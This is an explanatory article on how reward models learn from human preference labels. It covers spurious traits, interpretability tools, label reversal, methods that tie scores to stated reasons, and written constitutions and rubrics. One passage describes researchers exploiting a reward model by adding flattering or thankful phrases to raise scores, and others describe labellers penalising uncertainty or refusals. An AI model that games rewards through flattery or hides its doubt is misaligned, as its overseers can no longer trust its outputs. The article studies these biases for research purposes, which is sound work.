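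A strong effect is easy to misinterpret. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The response pairs suggest that labellers disliked unrequested mentions of sustainability, not that they were hostile to the environment. One user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, and one reply recommended a classic tuxedo while the other recommended rented or second-hand clothes for the planet's sake. Another user wanted help building a first website and got a reply about the environmental impact of web hosting. The model that wrote these responses had been instructed to represent diverse values, which probably explains why it brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it.

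A reward model trained on these labels could learn to give lower scores to any answer that discusses sustainability, even when the user has asked how to reduce their emissions. But irrelevance may not fully explain the labellers' aversion, because its strength varied with their politics and country.

HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Its labellers showed a 14-point preference against responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and a 7-point preference for direct advice over a clarifying question. They presumably wanted an answer where one was available, but a model trained on their labels could learn never to admit doubt.

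### Reversing labels and personalising one trait

Once a feature reveals an unwanted preference, a developer can find the pairs responsible. Movva and colleagues took the Chatbot Arena pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature and reversed their labels, so that the refusal became the preferred response. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2. On the safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 labels reversed. Performance on the other questions didn't change significantly.

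*UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to find superficial cues that reveal a dataset's labels. In RewardBench 2's safety questions, it found that responses containing certain apologetic refusals were always the correct ones. A reward model can therefore get some of these questions right by favouring apologies, so its safety score may partly reflect that preference rather than an ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

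Reversing the same labels also changes chatbot rankings, because Chatbot Arena uses its votes to rate models. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The method identifies the preference, but the researchers decided that it was wrong, and in some cases that is debatable. In one pair with a high value for the feature, the user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it, and the other declined because of the "implied harmful acts". The voter chose the interview, as many readers of dark fiction might. Reversing that label would overrule the voter's taste as well as make the model more cautious.

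Knowing what each feature represents also allows limited personalisation, because a developer can choose which features to adapt to the user. To find features on which people differ, Movva and colleagues modelled each labeller's weight for a feature as a draw from a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ. In Community Alignment, τ was largest for writing in paragraphs instead of lists, at 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. The mean weight β for paragraphs was −0.37, so most labellers preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

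The researchers then personalised only this weight, using up to 16 conversations per labeller. AUC on each labeller's other conversations rose by up to 1.1%. Methods that adapt everything may achieve larger gains, but this one can give people the format they like without learning their political views.

### Turning labels into written principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, skip the embeddings and ask a language model to propose reasons. In constitutional AI, a model judges responses by a list of written principles, called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues work in the other direction. They start with the judgements and look for the list c, of at most n principles, that maximises

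agreement(labellers' choices, a model's choices when it follows c)

Their algorithm searches for such a list as follows:

1. A language model reads a pair and the labeller's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, choosing the first response, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant.
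4. Software drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or don't help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by how many more labels they get right than wrong.

The researchers test a constitution by giving it to a model and having the model label new pairs. On test sets of 65 pairs from AlpacaEval, this revealed little, because GPT-4o already tended to agree with the labellers and a constitution made little difference. The researchers therefore also reversed the labels. On all 648 pairs in the dataset, GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 61% with one that the algorithm had extracted from half of the data. A short list of sentences thus overcame much of the model's default preference. It was still a crude summary of the labels, since GPT-4o would have matched about 66% by always reversing its own choice. In a smaller version of the experiment,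 GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance when given principles that GPT-4o had written.

The algorithm can also suggest why groups rate models differently. In PRISM, participants from one region rated Mistral 7B unusually highly, and the constitutions for that group favoured concise responses. Participants from another region rated Llama 2 7B unusually low, and the constitutions for that group often favoured more detail. These explanations are tentative because the researchers had only 30 pairs for one group and 80 for the other, too few to set some aside for testing.

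Different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well. Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle may match people's choices without having influenced them, and that someone could pick whichever principles support a prejudice about a group.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the ten strongest traits that each found in five datasets. After they controlled for length and the method's other traits, 43 of their 50 traits significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed Chatbot Arena voters' aversion to refusals and tended to produce broad principles, such as addressing the request with creativity and clarity. But when they combined both sets of traits in one regression on PKU-SafeRLHF, eight traits from Inverse Constitutional AI remained significant, compared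 with only four of their own. The two methods may therefore work best together.

### Experiments on the reward model

Both methods find traits that correlate with labellers' choices, but neither can show that a trait caused those choices. This matters less for predicting what training will do, because a reward model can learn any trait that predicts the labels, whatever the labellers' reasons. But the model may not learn every such trait, and it also has preferences from pretraining, as Christian and colleagues found with "Love" and "Freedom", so a developer has to test the model to find out what it rewards.

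Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why comparing the average scores of responses with and without a trait can mislead. If gloomy responses in the test data also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes only typos will seem to penalize gloom. To get two versions of a response that differ only in the trait, the researchers ask a language model to rewrite responses. But the language model also fixes the typos, so the versions still differ in more than the trait.

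To separate a trait's effect from that of incidental changes, Reber and colleagues rewrite each response twice. Suppose that a gloomy reply with typos scores 1, and that the score rises to 3 when GPT-4o makes it cheerful and corrects the spelling. GPT-4o then makes the cheerful version gloomy again, which gives a reply without typos that scores 2. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 1 point for cheerfulness, whereas comparing the first rewrite with the original would have given 2. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of such differences is an unbiased estimate of the trait's effect if the incidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the trait.

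This still requires someone to name the trait. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest traits that explain why a reward model scored one response above another. An explanation passes if adding the trait to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing the trait from the higher-scoring response lowers its score. The paper then uses DPO to train the language model to prefer explanations that pass.

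For one Llama-based reward model, 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed the test in both directions, compared with 48% of those from a trained explainer with 4 billion parameters. More than half of the trained explainer's explanations still failed in at least one direction, which is a reason to be wary of any account of a reward model that merely sounds plausible.

Researchers have also found biases in other leading reward models. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model repeatedly propose and refine possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing or invented content. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist, along with biases towards the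 styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular order.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also intervene in the reward model's internal computation. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with about 32,000 features per layer. They removed features one at a time and recorded how the score changed. Removing a feature that responded to "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02, so the reward model had been penalising that phrase.

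The researchers then wrote responses to exploit what they had found. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. So did telling the user "You're right" and admitting to a mistake. But removing the relevant features accounted for the whole score difference in only a few cases. They had also looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, and their test prompts were short.

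The reward model also gave much lower scores to responses containing web addresses. A reader of the post traced this to the labels in HH-RLHF, on which the model had been trained. When only one response in a pair contained "https://", labellers had rejected that response 940 times and chosen it 199 times. Many of the addresses were probably invented, so the labellers may have had good reason, but lowering the score for every web address also penalises working links.

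Something similar may have happened with words for groups of people. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that ten reward models gave systematically low scores to references to "Black people" and "Jews", among others, as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. They suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. If labellers reject hateful responses, and those responses mention certain groups more often than other responses do, a reward model can learn to penalise mentions of those groups as well as the hatred.

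Some newer methods try to make a reward model's preferences easier to understand. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) computes the score from sparse features, including one for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a written rubric, much as Inverse Constitutional AI turns labels into principles.

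### Deciding what to correct

A developer who has found an unwanted trait can edit the reward model or train it further. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only w, the weights that turn the hidden state into a score. It finds the traits that most influence scores on a new dataset and reduces the reward model's dependence on them. Across five reward models, this raised average results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points.

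He and colleagues trained reward models further on altered pairs. They kept the preferred response in each pair and added an unwanted trait, such as padding, to the rejected one, so that the trait no longer predicted the label. This raised a Mistral-based reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of superficial tricks from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing which traits to target. Targeting mattered more on a second benchmark, which tested for biases. Accuracy there rose from 69.0% to 74.5% with the altered pairs and to 70.1% with ordinary data.

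He and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to pick out the unwanted traits, meaning those that seemed unrelated to the quality of a response. One of the six it selected was repeating the user's circumstances or feelings to seem thorough and empathetic. The warm reply to the panicking presenter comes close to this when it acknowledges that the situation is stressful, and that may be why a labeller chose it.

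## Adding stated reasons to preference labels

A labeller who picked the warm reply to the panicking presenter could also say why, and such reasons can resolve ambiguities in the labels. When accuracy and length always go together, labels determine only the sum of their weights, a + b. If labellers say that accuracy mattered and length didn't, then b is 0 and the labels determine a. A reason can also provide more information than the label itself. A label carries at most one bit, and naming which of ten equally likely traits decided it adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

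### Labels on separate traits

The simplest way to collect reasons is to ask about each trait separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose labellers rated every response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team also collected comparisons of the responses, with the strength of each preference and a written explanation for it.

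A reward model trained on the ratings is easier to inspect because it predicts a score for each of five traits instead of a single number, but it wasn't more accurate. On RewardBench, the model trained on all five traits scored 92.4, one trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and a Bradley-Terry model that gave strong preferences more weight scored 92.7. Comparisons also recorded some preferences that the ratings didn't. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

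Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also use what people leave unsaid. They ask which of two mushrooms a person would pick, which one has the better colour, shape and so on, and which traits mattered. They infer that any trait the person doesn't mention was irrelevant to the choice. They then create new pairs by swapping those traits between the two mushrooms and keeping the label. Each mushroom has six traits, so a choice explained by colour alone can produce 2⁵ − 1, or 31, extra pairs. Across all 32 pairs, including the original, the preferred mushroom is the heavier one exactly half the time, so weight no longer predicts the label.

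With these questions, reward models became accurate after fewer comparisons than with plain choices, especially when only a few traits mattered. This held in simulations and in a study of 36 people, split into three groups of 12. People who compared every trait without saying which ones mattered found giving labels more frustrating than people who only compared mushrooms did. Those who answered all the questions weren't significantly more frustrated, but with such small groups, the study could have missed a modest difference. The researchers also gave participants a formula for tastiness, so they knew which traits mattered. Traits are harder to swap between replies than between mushrooms, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult for a trait such as toxicity.

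### A sentence of explanation

Labellers can also explain a choice in their own words. In NVIDIA's later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), they explained each comparison in one or two sentences. A keyword count linked 49.4% of these explanations to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and 31.2% to length. The count doesn't show whether labellers wanted more or less of a quality, since "too verbose" and "not verbose enough" both count towards length.

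Wang and colleagues used the explanations in the older dataset to test whether training on labels with reasons works better than training on labels alone. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to compare two responses. One copy learned only to name the better response, and another learned to write a labeller's explanation before naming it.

| RewardBench score | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
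|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Labels and explanations | 88.1 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |

Labels alone did better overall than labels with explanations. The explanations helped slightly on hard chat questions, which most resemble the training data, and hurt most on maths and programming. The researchers suggest that the model learns why a response is better more effectively by working it out for itself than by copying what people wrote. They had fewer than 7,000 training pairs and let labellers write freely, so they warn that a larger or more structured dataset could give a different result.

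Explanations written by a model have had better results. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, show a language model each pair with its label and ask why the chosen response is better. They then train the policy with DPO, but subtract an extra term from the loss:

γ log π(reason | prompt, both responses, label)

The term rewards the policy for being able to produce the reason, and γ sets its weight. The term follows from the chain rule, since the joint probability of a label and a reason is the probability of the label times the probability of the reason given the label.

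On one dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with reasons needed about 3,000 pairs to win 60% of comparisons with the starting model, while ordinary DPO needed about 9,000. GPT-4o judged the comparisons. The preferred responses in that dataset were shorter on average than the rejected ones, yet ordinary DPO produced answers more than five times as long as training with reasons did. A model trained with shuffled reasons, so that each went with the wrong pair, won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the correct reasons. Reversing the meaning of the reasons was nearly as harmful.

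These reasons contain no new information about the labeller, because the model that wrote them was given only the pair and the label. They add what the model has learned about why people usually prefer one response to another. That can help when the labels fit many explanations, most of them implausible, but it can't reveal an unusual reason that the labeller had.

### Tying the score to the reason

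Training a network to repeat a reason doesn't ensure that its scores depend on that reason. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) present ReCouPLe, a method designed to make the scores depend on the reason. In their example, a robot arm should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. In every training pair, one movement picks up a large red box and the other a small blue one, and the person prefers the large box. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly using colour alone, but it will then wrongly prefer a small red box to a large blue one.

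The reward model scores a movement as w · h, as in a reward model for text. Here h is a list of numbers that a trainable network computes from the movement, and w is a fixed list that a language model computes from a description of the task. The same language model turns the person's reason, such as "the cube is larger", into another list, e. ReCouPLe splits h into a part that points in the direction of e and a remainder at right angles to it:

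h = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ((h · e) / (e · e)) e

The score splits in the same way, into w · h₁ and w · h₂. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to w · h₁ alone, so the part of the score linked to the reason must account for the choice. In the stricter of two versions, a further term penalises the squared difference between the two movements' values of w · h₂. Another term limits the share of the total score that comes from w · h₁, so that the network doesn't discard w · h₂.

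Suppose an ordinary reward model scores the large red box 2 points above the small blue one, with 0.5 points due to size and 1.5 to colour. Swapping the colours changes the large box's lead to 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the model picks the small box. If ReCouPLe's split separates size from colour, the 1.5 points from colour no longer help to explain the label, and they add a penalty proportional to 1.5² = 2.25. Training therefore reduces the effect of colour and increases that of size.

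Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots handling cubes. The table shows how often reward models trained on two tasks ranked movements correctly after the colours were swapped. The middle row shows results for a method that trains on the reasons as an additional goal but doesn't split the score.

| Training | Picking, from simulator data | Placing, from simulator data | Picking, from images | Pushing, from images |
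|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 60% | 82% | 17% | 67% |
| Labels and reasons, no split | 62% | 80% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82% | 94% | 71% | 99% |

Just including the reasons helped little on three of the four tests, so the gain depends on how training uses them. Reasons also weren't always needed. The larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. Training on four tasks instead of two raised the labels-only model's accuracy at picking from images from 17% to 53%. On one of the four tasks using simulator data, that model scored 91%, compared with 86% for ReCouPLe.

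A developer wouldn't need a reason for every label. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, ReCouPLe still ranked 78% of the colour-swapped picking movements correctly. It also worked when the researchers replaced the single reason with 16 differently worded ones.

All of these tests used simulated robot control, and software generated both the labels and the reasons. In the cube tasks, only size mattered, and the software always gave it as the reason. A person choosing between two pieces of advice may have several reasons and mention only one. The stricter version then penalises the unmentioned reasons as if they were spurious. Hwang and colleagues' looser version only requires the stated reason to account for more of the difference than everything else, and it did better on a robot benchmark where the reasons varied.

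### When people give the wrong reason

People may not know why they chose something. In a study described by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

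Something similar may affect preference labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may have preferred what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. A labeller swayed by the order would presumably give some other reason, such as clarity. Tying the score to that reason would teach the reward model something false about clarity, whereas a label without a reason would not specify a cause.

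*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) measured how much real people's reasons help. A language model listed reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condensed them into ten traits, such as humour and emotional depth for films. Each of 899 people then made 20 choices, about half of them between films and the others between responses to moral dilemmas. Some people only chose. Others also saw, after each choice, what the software would infer about three traits, and could confirm each inference, remove it or move it along a five-step scale. For films, the scale ran from wanting to skip something to loving it.

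The model of each person is a list w of ten weights. Fitting it means minimising

Bradley-Terry loss + (λ/2) |w|² + (μ/2) |w − w̄|²

where w̄ holds the weights that the person's corrections imply. The number λ keeps all the weights small, and μ sets how much the model trusts the corrections. With μ at 0, it learns from the choices alone. The table shows changes in accuracy at predicting choices that the model hadn't been fitted to, in percentage points.

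| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named traits instead of ten random combinations of features | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding confirmed and removed inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding inferences moved along the scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The −0.7 change could be due to chance, but the other changes are statistically significant. The corrections helped less as the model saw more choices. On the dilemmas, the most accurate models gave the corrections less weight than the researchers had at first.

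The largest gains came from the list of named traits, which required only participants' choices. But random combinations are a weak baseline. On films, ten combinations selected only because they varied most between options did about as well as the named traits.

Participants also compared two summaries of their tastes, one based on their choices alone and the other on their choices and corrections. They preferred the summary that used corrections in every group, including the film group, where corrections hadn't improved the predictions. That people approve of a description of their preferences is therefore weak evidence that it will predict their choices.

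### Pairs that differ in one trait

A developer who doubts people's explanations can decide in advance which traits ought to matter. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, leave that decision to a language model and build training pairs around its answer. Their method, Crome, adds to an existing preference dataset as follows:

1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the traits that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
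2. It rewrites a good answer to make it worse in one of these traits, or a poor answer to make it better, and changes as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred response.
3. Software takes two answers and places them under an unrelated question. Neither is any use there, so the pair counts as a tie.
4. The researchers keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on them together with the original data.

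For a tie, the loss is −½ [log σ(g) + log σ(−g)], where g is the gap between the two scores. It is lowest when g is 0. Ties are included because an edit rarely changes only one thing. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the edited pair alone could teach the reward model to score longer answers higher. Under an unrelated question, the two answers should score the same despite the difference in length. This works without anyone listing spurious features such as length beforehand.

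Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. These are the RewardBench results for Bradley-Terry models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
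| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Most of the improvement over RRM was in safety, and Crome did worse on both kinds of chat. For models that compare two answers directly instead of scoring each, the average rose from 82.5 with RRM to 87.8 with Crome. Crome was more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, such as paraphrases and answers with irrelevant additions. When each model chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties.

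Crome depends heavily on the model that names the traits and edits the answers. With the weaker Gemma 3 27B in this role, its lead over RRM in direct comparisons shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. The theory behind Crome also assumes that quality depends only on the listed traits. If labellers valued something Gemini didn't list, such as a well-timed joke, the edited pairs wouldn't teach that preference. The ties wouldn't necessarily remove it, though, because they only teach that a joke has no value when it answers the wrong question.

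### Principles taken from people's comments

Another way to use reasons is to turn them into yes-or-no questions. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40,821 pairs of responses that more than 7,000 people had commented on in writing. DeepSeek V3 extracted principles from the comments, such as "includes inline comments: no", and had to cite the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a principle only if all three labellers' comments contained something similar. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. In a small check, the majority of three people agreed with 88.9% of them.

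The reward model reads a prompt, one response and a principle, and predicts whether the response satisfies it. Its score is

log Pr(yes) − log Pr(no)

which is the log-odds of a yes. Users can change what the model rewards by giving it another principle, without new labels or training.

Wang and colleagues compared this model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between similar prompts and responses. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style biases reward models' scores, this model scored 83.6 and the Bradley-Terry model scored 78.5. On the hardest pairs, the scores were 80.5 and 64.2, but the Bradley-Terry model did better on the easy ones. On JudgeBench, which mainly tests correctness, this model scored 76.3 and the Bradley-Terry model scored 68.9.

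Part of this advantage came from giving the model the principle best suited to each category of question during the test, which a Bradley-Terry model can't use. When the researchers always used "accuracy of information" instead, the scores fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench. The model still led by 3.4 points on RM-Bench, but by only 2 on JudgeBench.

The earlier HelpSteer2 test found that reasons made a model worse. That model had to write a whole explanation before choosing, while the later one answers a single question about a single response and uses reasons that three people supported. These differences probably explain the opposite results, though nobody has tested them separately. Requiring agreement discards any reason that only one labeller gave, even if that person noticed something the others missed.

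### Written rules for a whole model

Developers also write down principles for all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticised and revised its own responses using a list of principles, and learned to imitate the revisions. Then a model chose which of two responses better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. People still compared responses for helpfulness.

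Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, hoping this will help Claude in situations that no rule covers. The new document keeps a few fixed prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the text in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. Claude writes many kinds of this synthetic data, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

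OpenAI intended the first version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, as guidelines for researchers and labellers creating RLHF data, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI’s New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*. OpenAI was also working on ways for models to learn from the document directly. In deliberative alignment, which it introduced in December 2024, reasoning models learn the text of safety rules and think through the relevant ones before answering. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of instructions to the model, including a "chain of command" that sets which instructions take priority when they conflict.

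A rubric applies the same idea to a single prompt. It lists criteria, an AI grader decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is

r(x, y) = v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + vₖcₖ

where each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each v is the number of points it earns. For the panicking presenter, a rubric might give three points for a practical suggestion and two for acknowledging the stress. Because the rubric covers only this prompt, its points for sympathy don't apply to replies about train timetables. Somebody still has to choose the criteria and points, and human comparisons can help with that. Lv and colleagues, for example, used their experts' choices between research reports to train a model that writes rubrics.

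Written principles are easier to criticize than preferences stored only in a model's weights, because people can read the principles and object to specific sentences without first having to discover what the model learned. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a target for training and evaluation, and as something outsiders can debate.

But principles leave out cases, just as the traveller forgot to rule out long layovers. They also need interpretation. "Be warm when the user is distressed" doesn't specify how many words of sympathy to write before the advice, which a comparison between two actual replies settles for that case.

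### What human labels still do

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. For maths and programming, software can check the answer, although it may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". Wang and colleagues note that recent general-purpose models with downloadable weights, including Google's Gemma, are trained on both human feedback and rewards from automatic checks, because the two complement each other. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 also combined users' ratings with rewards for correctness and safety.

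People also check the work of AI labellers. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a language model described each preference pair, listing the traits a good response needed and writing guidelines for judging it. Liu and colleagues had people review 500 of these descriptions. The reviewers agreed with the model on whether a question was objective 87.4% of the time, and rated its lists of traits and its guidelines above 4 out of 5 on average.

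Human preferences also reach training indirectly, through AI graders. OpenAI built a reasoning model to rank responses according to the Model Spec and prompted it only to apply the text. The company acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its rankings, and that a different model might interpret the text differently. Replacing labellers with such a grader therefore keeps learned preferences in the process but makes them harder to trace to anyone's choices.

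These sources show that human judgements were still used in training in 2025, both directly and through graders. They don't show how much the leading companies rely on human judgements, or how much that reliance has shrunk as AI labels have become cheaper.

Graders can have biases that their written principles don't cover. Wang and colleagues tested one published grader, RewardAnything, which compares responses by written criteria. It picked the better response 77% of the time when that response came first and 65% when it came second. They also found that graders that reason at length did worse than quick ones at judging traits such as clarity and repetition. The reasoning version of their own grader scored 83.8 on a test of following principles, compared with 91.6 for the quick version. They suspect that training on problems with correct answers makes reasoning models give correctness too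 much weight, even when the principle concerns something else.

Comparisons can help find such faults, as well as faults in the rules themselves. OpenAI asked members of the public to rank four responses to each prompt by their own preference, without reading the Model Spec, and then compared their rankings with its grader's. Where the two differ, the rules may omit something people care about, or the grader may have misread the rules. People may also prefer something the company has deliberately ruled out, in which case changing the rules to match the rankings would be a mistake.
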